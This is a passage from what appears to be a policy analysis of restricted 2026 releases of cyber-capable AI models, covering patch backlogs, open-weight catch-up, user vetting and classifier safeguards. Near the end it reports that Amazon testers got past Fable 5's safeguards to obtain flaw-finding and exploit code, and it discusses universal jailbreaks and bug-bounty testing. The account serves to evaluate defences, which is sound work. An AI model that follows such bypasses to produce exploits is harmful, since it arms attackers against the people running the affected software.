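Organisations with their own security engineers have repaired flaws much faster. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, is the best-documented example. However, it was not a Glasswing partner and had a separate arrangement with Anthropic, according to Privacy Guides' *Mozilla Used Mythos to Fix 271 Firefox Bugs* (2026).

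According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, engineers first built a system around an older model, Opus 4.6. The system tells a model that a particular file contains a flaw and asks it to find the flaw and write a test that triggers it. Running the test filters out many false alarms before a person reads anything. Engineers then discard reports of flaws they already know about, judge how serious the others are and assign someone to fix them. When Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview, it only had to change the model.

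Mythos Preview found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security flaws from all sources in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month through most of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla admits that they worked long days.

Mozilla usually gives a high rating to any flaw that causes certain kinds of memory error, without checking whether an exploit is possible, so a highly rated flaw may not let an attacker take over the browser. Firefox has several layers of protection, and an attacker normally has to combine several flaws to get past them. In Mozilla's logs, the model repeatedly tried one method of getting past these layers and failed, because engineers had redesigned that part of the browser after earlier attacks. A redesign like this can make some flaws useless to attackers even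 if defenders haven't found them.

Other companies report similar speed. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The Decoder reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, included five times as many patches as usual in one release. These companies are describing their own work, and none can know how many flaws are left. Still, the same family of models led to a growing backlog in open-source software and a burst of repairs at Mozilla, so the difference must come mainly from the people who receive the reports.

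### Why the backlog grows

Somebody has to check each finding before it is useful. Anthropic pays six security firms to reproduce flaws, judge their severity and write reports for maintainers, and calls this human review the limiting step in the process. Between May and November, the models produced almost 15,000 new candidate flaws, while the firms reviewed about 4,500.

Skipping the review would waste maintainers' time. In May, Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reported that reviewers had confirmed as real 90.6% of 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. According to The Decoder, the reviewers rated only 62.4% high or critical. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

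In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The dashboard's November total for such reports was only 3,225. Anthropic says it lowered the total after discovering that many reports were duplicates, so some maintainers presumably read about the same flaw twice.

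Stenberg, curl's maintainer, received 45 reports and had published 34 by early November. Of those, he had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and was still assessing nine. Projects that are less thoroughly checked than curl may benefit more from the scanner, but they may have nobody with Stenberg's experience to sort the reports.

A patch then has to reach the machines that need it. Techzine describes a flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. The model wrote an exploit that would let an attacker run a fake bank website that users could not tell from the real one. After wolfSSL's developers fix the library, each manufacturer still has to put the new version into its own routers or industrial controllers, and the owners have to install the update. Some owners never do, and a factory may be unable to stop a machine long enough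 to update it.

Even Mozilla, whose browser can update itself, normally keeps detailed reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update late. Anthropic's new disclosure policy makes an exception for software that is hard to update, such as the software that runs critical infrastructure, and Anthropic will agree on a timetable with the vendor, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A head start of a few months is of little use to the owner of a device patched once a year.

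### How soon others catch up

The first rival to Mythos Preview appeared within weeks. In April, Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts. By mid-May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, had done the same, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). By then, Mythos Preview had improved to six of ten and had also finished the industrial simulation it failed in April.

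Five weeks is too short an estimate for exploit writing, because GPT-5.5 was still far behind at it. GPT-6 Astra caught up in September, but OpenAI held back the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, so the head start could last longer for exploit writing than for general hacking.

Rivals that host their models can also keep safeguards in place, which open-weight developers cannot. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cybersecurity and biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The time until an open-weight model catches up is therefore the most useful estimate of how long a restriction has any effect.

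AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cybersecurity abilities similar to those of the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was about seven months on simulated networks, where The Decoder notes that the evidence is weaker. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

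Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by about four months in general capabilities. In the organisation's newer *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, matched the scores closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. The two estimates use different tests and models, so the longer cybersecurity lag doesn't show that the gap has started growing again.

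If open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between early August and early November 2026. GLM-5.3 was announced in August. If Barry's figure counts back from that date, the model matched closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. An average lag may also underestimate how long it takes to match a model that was unusually far ahead. AISI had estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above this trend.

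Open-weight developers can lengthen the gap by waiting to release the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting flaws. Two weeks allows some extra testing but gives software maintainers very little time.

Meanwhile, the strongest closed models have improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted route in. They succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The typical successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

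AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were trying to stop them, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than intended. But the result shows why one estimate of the head start isn't enough. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one could match GPT-6 Astra's September result between January and April 2027, even if maintainers have by then fixed everything Mythos Preview found.

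### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula can combine the two quantities. Suppose that maintainers patch half the reported flaws in *m* days, half of the remainder in the next *m* days, and so on. After a head start of *T* days, the share they have patched is

1 − 2^(−*T*/*m*)

The numbers below are illustrative. The two head starts, 120 and 210 days, correspond roughly to AISI's lag of four to seven months.

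| Time to patch half the flaws | Share patched after 120 days | Share patched after 210 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 75% | 91% |
| 180 days | 37% | 55% |

When maintainers are slow, waiting three more months raises the share patched from 37% to 55%. Helping those maintainers work three times as fast raises the share to 75% without extra waiting. A developer in this position would do better to pay for engineers than to extend the restriction, if engineers are available and the maintainers want them.

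Glasswing's totals suggest that open-source maintainers are slower than either row of the table assumes. They had received 1,596 reports by 22 May, and 164 days later they had patched 629 flaws. Even if all those patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them, which implies that *m* is about 227 days. Some patches must have been for later reports, so *m* could be higher. It could also be lower, because the reports include false alarms and duplicates, which nobody can patch.

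This seems to contradict Techzine's report in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But that average presumably includes only flaws that had already been patched. Few of the flaws had been reported more than a couple of months earlier, so the average left out those that take longer to patch. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had disclosed by then.

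The formula also leaves out several things that matter to a developer:

- **Flaws that nobody has reported.** The calculation starts when a maintainer receives a report. Anthropic had reported only about 13% of its candidates by November, and there are other flaws that its models have not found. A flaw reported on day 90 of a 120-day head start has 30 days left.
- **Attackers who study patches.** The formula treats a flaw as harmless once a patch exists, which ignores the patch gap. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed Firefox and Windows flaws into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each.
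- **Differences in importance.** One open flaw in an encryption library can do more damage than hundreds in obscure programs. If maintainers fix the easy flaws first, 75% patched may still leave most of the danger.
- **Attacks that need several flaws.** This makes the formula too pessimistic. If an attacker needs two particular flaws and each has a 25% chance of being open, both will be open only about 6% of the time, assuming that maintainers fix them independently. The protection is weaker if the attacker can substitute other flaws.

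The share patched is most useful for comparing plans, such as waiting longer or hiring more reviewers. It isn't the probability that the public will be safe on the day the restriction ends.

### Disclosing a capability

The slow repairs are relevant to an older argument about whether AI developers should copy the customs of software security. Shevlane and Dafoe argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that AI researchers had borrowed too freely from the debate over publishing software flaws. Publication helps both attackers and defenders, and which side gains more depends on the field.

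Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, they consider whether there are resources to look for a solution, whether a good one exists and how difficult it is to spread. A software flaw usually has a fix, which the vendor can easily copy to millions of computers. If a language model writes convincing lies, however, the weakness is in its readers, and a software patch can't fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that disclosure often favours defenders in software but that researchers could not assume the same for AI.

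Software's disclosure custom was harder to apply to Mythos Preview than it should have been. Most of the flaws the model finds can be fixed, but open-source maintainers lacked the people to write the fixes, and some of those fixes will reach devices very slowly. The framework predicts this well because it covers the resources needed for a solution and how the solution spreads, as well as whether one exists. The broad contrast between software and AI explains less, since in 2026 Mozilla and an overworked volunteer had the same kind of problem but very different prospects of solving it.

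The growing chance that someone else will find the same flaw is a reason to tell maintainers about individual flaws quickly, but not to give everybody the model. A published model helps attackers with every program they point it at, not just the one affected by a published flaw.

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed adapting the custom of vulnerability disclosure to dangerous AI abilities. A developer or outside tester that discovers such an ability in a model would report the evidence to a central coordinator. The coordinator would assess the report and pass it to agencies and companies that could prepare defences. The aim is to give them as much time as possible to prepare, even when there is no single flaw to fix.

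Anthropic did much of this itself in April 2026. This was quicker than waiting for a government office to set up a process, but it left defenders dependent on one company's choices. Techzine reports that Anthropic only later allowed Glasswing partners to share their findings more widely with regulators and open-source maintainers. A coordinator could not have written the patches, but it could have arranged this sharing from the start and might have combined reports from several AI companies, so that a maintainer didn't have to sort them separately.

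The British response to Zero Energy was closer to the proposal. AISI tested the models, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises on computer security, publicly told British organisations to reconsider their risk assessments. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, added that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But the warning came on 1 December, almost three months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Officials may have known earlier, since the NCSC had helped review the simulated network, but a hospital or water company that relied on the public warning had no extra time to prepare before the release.

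Such organisations could have used the time even without a patch. A hospital can disconnect an old scanner from the internet, restrict which computers may contact it and watch for unusual traffic. These precautions may be the only protection available for devices that nobody will update, but the people responsible have no reason to take them until they know about the capability.

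## Choosing the first users and checking them

A head start helps only the defenders who get the model, so a developer has to decide who qualifies, what to verify about them, what they may do with the model, what records to keep and how to revoke access.

Developers have chosen users in two ways. Anthropic itself picked the members of Project Glasswing, largely for the importance of their software. In later programmes, people apply and the developer admits those who can prove who they are and what work they do. Picking partners protects many people through a few users, while applications can reach good defenders the developer has never heard of.

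### Picking partners for Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. It added about 150 more in June, and said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners were based in more than 15 countries and included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors that were mostly missing from the first group.

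This uses a small number of places efficiently, because one repair by a major software maker protects all its customers. But an important organisation can still have careless staff or weak security. Each new partner therefore had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

### Applying for access

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a passport or other photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

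The second tier, Red Team Access, is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. They may use the models to develop exploits, so Anthropic wants evidence that others can confirm. A testing firm needs a credential in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without one can instead show, among other things, that it has been registered for a year and employs at least two certified testers. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Each organisation can give up to 75 people access.

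Specialized Access allows up to 25 people to run high-risk tests on systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews applications for this tier with the US government. It forbids extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data in every tier.

OpenAI began piloting its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and offered participants $10 million in credits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI*. In May it gave a limited group a new model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained the model mainly to refuse less and did not mean it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, which was already public. The vetting therefore controlled access to weaker safeguards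 much more than access to greater ability.

The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and vulnerability research. An organisation in the Red tier still needs separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the newest of the specialised models.

Biology programmes depend more on institutions. When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, it accepted only qualified business customers in the United States, such as Amgen and Moderna, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. The application form, OpenAI's *Request access*, asks for research with a clear public benefit, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person accountable for safety.

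OpenAI has since divided GPT-Rosalind into two tiers. Discovery is for everyday tasks such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, while Research gives a limited set of organisations the most capable version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the company monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users. Research users have passed a further review, so OpenAI apparently treats checks before access and monitoring afterwards as partial substitutes for each other.

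Anthropic's equivalent, the Life Sciences Verification Program, was an invite-only beta in early September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). By late November, Anthropic was letting life scientists apply. Approval for cybersecurity work does not remove the biology safeguards, so a security researcher approved for that work cannot automatically get help with virology.

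The three programmes with the most detailed public terms differ mainly in whether they admit individuals and whether approved users can serve customers.

| | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an individual apply? | Yes, for the lowest tier | Yes, for Blue | No, an institution or the head of a US university lab applies |
| Identity check | Photo ID, plus business details for organisations | Identity verification, and a physical security key for individuals | Government ID and basic business details |
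| Use on behalf of customers | Only with separate approval for each service or product | No, though OpenAI has a separate partner programme | No |
| Can the customer avoid data retention? | Only with an exemption | Not by default | Not by default |

### What the checks can establish

A passport and a company register can show who someone is and that their employer exists, but not what they intend to do. Banks have a similar problem with money laundering, so they identify customers when they open an account and then watch for suspicious transactions. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) recommends the same combination for AI models in biology. A developer that only checks identities will miss a customer who gradually starts to misuse the model, while one that only monitors activity may detect the misuse without knowing who is responsible.

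Monitoring is difficult in biology. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that a single request can look legitimate even when it is part of a dangerous project. The developer therefore has to keep records of requests and look for patterns across them.

Record-keeping deters some of the customers a developer most wants to help. A security team that asks about unrepaired flaws in its own products, for example, has to let another company store those questions. By default, the Cyber Verification Program also requires that people can review requests flagged by automatic filters. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support this, so Anthropic admits Bedrock customers only if they already have an exemption from data retention. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the records on cloud storage they control,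 with automatic monitoring still running.

Developers also rely on customers' own accounts of their security. Anthropic asks Red Team applicants to formally declare that they run background checks on staff and control the devices staff use. It does not describe any inspections. *Know Your Scientist* defends relying on research institutions, which already vet scientists through hiring, training and ethics review. This saves developers from duplicating that work, but they also repeat any mistakes the institutions make.

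The restrictions on serving customers prevent an approved company from giving unapproved users access to the model. Under the Cyber Verification Program, a security firm can get approval to do work for clients, but its own staff must operate the model and review what they hand over. Clients can't prompt the model or see its raw output.

Price mainly limits access for volunteers. At the starting price of Mythos 5.2, a project that fed in 100 million tokens of code and received 10 million in return would pay $1,200, a trivial sum for a bank but not for an unpaid maintainer. On Anthropic's Pro plan for individuals, Mythos models are available only with extra usage credits. OpenAI offers some US university labs free places for GPT-Rosalind, and its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes sponsored access for trusted developers of tools against biological threats.

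Taking access away is easier, but it depends on someone noticing a problem. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. An organisation that exceeds its limit on users in the higher tiers loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which sets the terms for its general models in biology, requires customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours and lets the company suspend them without a refund.

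### The select agent programme

The United States has screened users of dangerous pathogens for much longer. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American microbiologist with white supremacist connections, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier. Congress responded with a law regulating transfers of such material. After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the controls to everyone who possesses or uses certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents.

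The Federal Select Agent Program works roughly as follows:

1. A laboratory registers with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture. It lists the agents it will hold and the work it will do, and appoints a responsible official.
2. The FBI checks each person who will have access. The law excludes several groups, including fugitives and people convicted of serious crimes.
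3. Government inspectors examine the laboratory's safety and security.
4. The laboratory keeps records of its stocks and of who can reach them. It needs approval before sending an agent to another registered laboratory, and it must report any theft, loss or release.
5. Registrations and personal clearances expire after no more than three years. Officials can also withdraw them earlier.

For the most dangerous agents, the employer must also assess whether each person is suitable and keep watching for signs of trouble. Violators can go to prison. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) notes that this is the only overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, and that it covers only certain agents.

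Unlike officials, an AI developer cannot search FBI files and would find it hard to inspect thousands of customers' offices. It should be able to compensate by monitoring use more closely than officials do, provided that it keeps the records and someone reads them.

The anthrax case also shows how little credentials can reveal about intent. The US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, sent the letters, but he died in 2008 before any trial. If the department was right, the attacker was who he claimed to be, worked for a respectable employer and had a good reason to handle anthrax.

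#### What the rules did to research

Scientists feared that the rules introduced after 2001 would drive people out of the field. To check, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues compared papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the programme (*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, 2010).

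After 2002 the numbers of papers and authors increased, and a few powerful institutions did not come to dominate the research, although some people had expected them to. But authors entered and left the field more quickly than in research on *Klebsiella*. Researchers also published far fewer papers per million dollars of funding, and Dias and colleagues estimated that each select agent paper required two to five times as much funding as before.

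The study can't show how much of this was due to the rules. The government spent much more on biodefence after the anthrax letters, which could have increased the number of papers even if the rules discouraged many scientists. The same spending could also make research look less efficient, because papers appear years after a grant, and money spent on secure buildings or vaccine development may produce few papers. Two pathogens are also a small sample.

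Still, the contrast between total output and output per dollar is useful for judging access to AI models. A developer can truthfully report that its programme gains users every month while many qualified people abandon their applications. It would learn more by also counting abandoned applications, long waits and approved users whose legitimate work the safeguards block.

### Where selection has gone wrong

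#### People who should not have had access

Unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview during its restricted release. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, the White House turned against its earlier policy of giving restricted models to selected defenders because of reports of unauthorised access to such models and because people could sometimes get past the safeguards of public ones.

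The argument for restriction assumes that only people the developer approved use the model, so unauthorised access weakens it even though the developer can close the account. Each additional organisation also brings more accounts that someone could misuse.

A developer and a government may also disagree about who is trustworthy. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that US officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A telecommunications company is a natural choice if the aim is to protect software that millions of people depend on, but the officials were judging partners by their links to China. A programme that recruits internationally will probably face the same objection.

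#### People left out

By June, Project Glasswing had about 200 members, and Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. The programme had therefore reached at most about one in a thousand of them. Most countries had no member, although many of them used software that members maintained.

A small maintainer might benefit indirectly when Anthropic scanned its code, but couldn't decide what to scan or ask the model for help fixing a flaw. A small company was also at a commercial disadvantage, since a larger competitor could find flaws in its own products months earlier and advertise the better security. Smaller cloud companies had faced a similar disadvantage in 2018, when they learned of Meltdown and Spectre from the news.

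Governments outside the United States had reasons to worry even if their companies were members. In late June the US government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, but customers abroad didn't know when they would get it. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a short list of government-approved customers. Semafor reports that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. The biology programmes also favour Americans. OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind, for example, is open only to laboratories at US universities.

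*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (Stimson Center, 2026) argues that restrictions like these concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, and divert money and attention from making software more resilient. The concern about power is well founded, because the developer decides which companies get a valuable tool and may compete with them or sell them other products. The claim about diverted resources is weaker, because Anthropic also paid for reviews and repairs while restricting the model. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind.

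### Giving more defenders the benefits

Anthropic's main reply to the complaint about access is that defenders can benefit from a model without controlling it. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model towards harmful tasks. In August the company began working with security firms to build Mythos 5 into their products. A customer of such a product might receive suggested patches but could not ask the model for an exploit.

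This distinction is sensible, and it lets a small hospital benefit without employing anyone who could pass the Red Team checks. But a list of unrepaired flaws can help an attacker as well as a defender, so the product still has to control whose code it scans. Customers also depend on a security firm to choose which tasks the model performs.

The same announcement included a $35 million fund for open-source security, on top of $4 million that Anthropic had already donated. The new money comes as credits for using Claude, which can pay for scanning code and drafting patches but not for the extra people that maintainers need.

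Since October, individual maintainers and independent researchers have been able to apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos models. This resolves much of the original complaint about small maintainers, provided they can pay for the model and will submit identity documents. OpenAI lets individuals apply for Daybreak Blue, but its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards in that tier. Individuals who pass the checks therefore get no extra help from the company's best model.

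Some critics would widen access further. Homeland Security Newswire argues that as many defenders as possible should have these tools, even if some malicious people get them too. It compares this with open-source software and with bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Both make weaknesses easier to see, but they also bring in many more people to repair them.

The comparison is most convincing for tasks such as reviewing code, writing patches and investigating attacks. It is less convincing for writing exploits, which defenders need to do far less often. More users would also add to the backlog of reports that open-source maintainers already have. The tiers in the Cyber Verification Program roughly follow this division between tasks, which seems better than opening everything or admitting only a few hundred large organisations.

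A tiered system leaves open who should decide on access. One of OpenAI's criteria is an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which gives the company wide discretion over whom to admit. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, should assign AI systems to tiers and oversee who may use them. This would reduce the developer's conflict of interest, but it would probably be slower than a two-day review, and foreign applicants might not trust another country's institute any more than they trust an American company.

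## Widening access and ending the restriction

Vetting programmes cannot admit everyone who could use a strong model, and most people's work does not involve exploits or viruses. The main solution in 2026 was to release one model in two versions, a public one with strong safeguards and a restricted one with fewer. The developer can then widen access gradually by changing which requests the public version answers.

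### One model in two forms

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said broader access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports that by 28 May the company cited "swift progress" and planned a wide release within weeks. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the safeguards.

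On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. When Fable's classifiers blocked a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answered instead.

Anthropic then adjusted the public form several times.

| Date in 2026 | Public form | Restricted form | Main change for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | None | Mythos Preview | None |
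| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | A Mythos-level model, with broad blocks on cybersecurity and biology |
| 1 July | Fable 5, after a suspension | Mythos 5 | A stricter cybersecurity classifier with more false alarms |
| 7 August | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | About 85% fewer switches to a weaker model on biology questions |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 | Permission to look for software flaws, but not to write exploits |
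| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks |

The September change was the most important because it gave the public an ability that Anthropic had partly withheld. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the classifiers still redirected requests for penetration tests, exploits, and searches for flaws in compiled programs whose source code the user doesn't have.

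The public version, Fable, can do most of what the restricted version, Mythos, can. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The gap was larger on a coding test in September, when Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%.

Some limits apply to both forms. While training the 5.2 models, Anthropic held back gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models, according to Help Net Security. Vetted users can't get these gains either, because the limit is in the underlying model. Anthropic disclosed this limit, but in June it had hidden others. It withdrew them after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage", Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude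 Fable 5*. Hidden limits are a poor safeguard even when there is a good reason for them, because a user who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the model failed or the developer held it back.

### How the safety margin works

In July, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water system, help attackers far more than defenders. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block all of them.
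- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, are part of many security professionals' jobs. Anthropic expected to block these too, until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.
- Low-risk dual uses include scanning public systems and finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic expected to allow many of these requests but still block a large fraction.
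- Benign uses include debugging, installing patches and investigating break-ins. Anthropic wanted to allow all of them.

A hired penetration tester and a criminal may send a model the same request. The tester has permission to test the system, but a classifier usually can't establish that from the request. A restricted version of the model is therefore useful even if the public version has a good classifier, because the vetting programme provides information about the user that the classifier doesn't have.

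A classifier can err by missing a harmful request or by blocking a harmless one (a false positive). The developer can catch more harmful requests by also blocking those that are probably harmless but not clearly so. Anthropic calls this extra blocking the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

An invented example shows why a larger margin can be expensive. Suppose that users send a million requests, of which 100 are harmful.

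| | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Small margin: catches 90% of harmful requests and blocks 0.1% of harmless ones | 90 | About 1,000 |
| Large margin: catches 99% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones | 99 | About 10,000 |

The larger margin blocks nine more harmful requests and about 9,000 more harmless ones. This may be worthwhile if each harmful request could lead to a serious attack, but almost everyone who notices the safeguard will be an honest user.

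The safety margin also reduces the damage from jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many jailbreaks unlock only one behaviour. If that behaviour falls within the margin, the attacker gets help with something that was probably harmless. A narrow jailbreak can also unlock a harmful behaviour, but the most worrying jailbreaks are universal ones, which unlock a range of harmful behaviours. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it also relies on its other safeguards.

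### What honest users lose

Early data showed that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to the weaker model, according to SecurityWeek. This overall figure is a poor guide to how often the switch affects people who work in security, since they are far more likely to trigger the classifiers than someone who uses the model to write reports.

Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had automatically redirected his routine work on responding to break-ins and basic digital forensics. Anthropic later listed responding to break-ins as a benign use, so these redirects seem to have been mistakes or part of the safety margin. Fable 5 also cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, which made it a poor choice for someone who would often get an answer from Opus anyway.

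Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs customers' requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). Anthropic had said in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time.

Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks considerably. It estimated that the September update would cut cybersecurity interventions by about 60% per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, and the November update cut cybersecurity blocks by about another 60%. If the two figures were comparable, about 16% of the original blocks would remain, but this is only a rough guide because the November figure also covers other products.

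These figures also don't measure the classifiers' accuracy. A developer can reduce blocks by getting better at recognising harmless requests, by shrinking the safety margin or by permitting something it used to forbid. In September Anthropic did at least the first and third. Restrictions on biology eased less than the figures suggest, because the August update mainly helped with everyday health and educational questions (Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026)). Fable 5.1 still redirected biology research to Opus models.

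### What outside testers found

Amazon, which also sells access to Claude through its cloud service, ran the best-known outside test of Fable 5. Its researchers bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

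Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to its strongest models. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic admitted the classifier would also block harmless requests more often during routine coding.

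The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after this change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". At the time, Anthropic wanted to restore access to its models, so CAISI's own account of its tests would be more convincing.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated tests from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Before the 5.2 release, AISI and the research groups METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model. Those tests help to judge what the model can do and how it behaves, but they don't by themselves show how well Fable's classifiers work.

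The Amazon test is especially informative because Anthropic did not want its result, and most of the favourable results have reached the public through Anthropic. Failure to find a universal jailbreak is reassuring only to the extent that testers tried hard to find one. Anthropic also launched a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security problems, where outside researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5.

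### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

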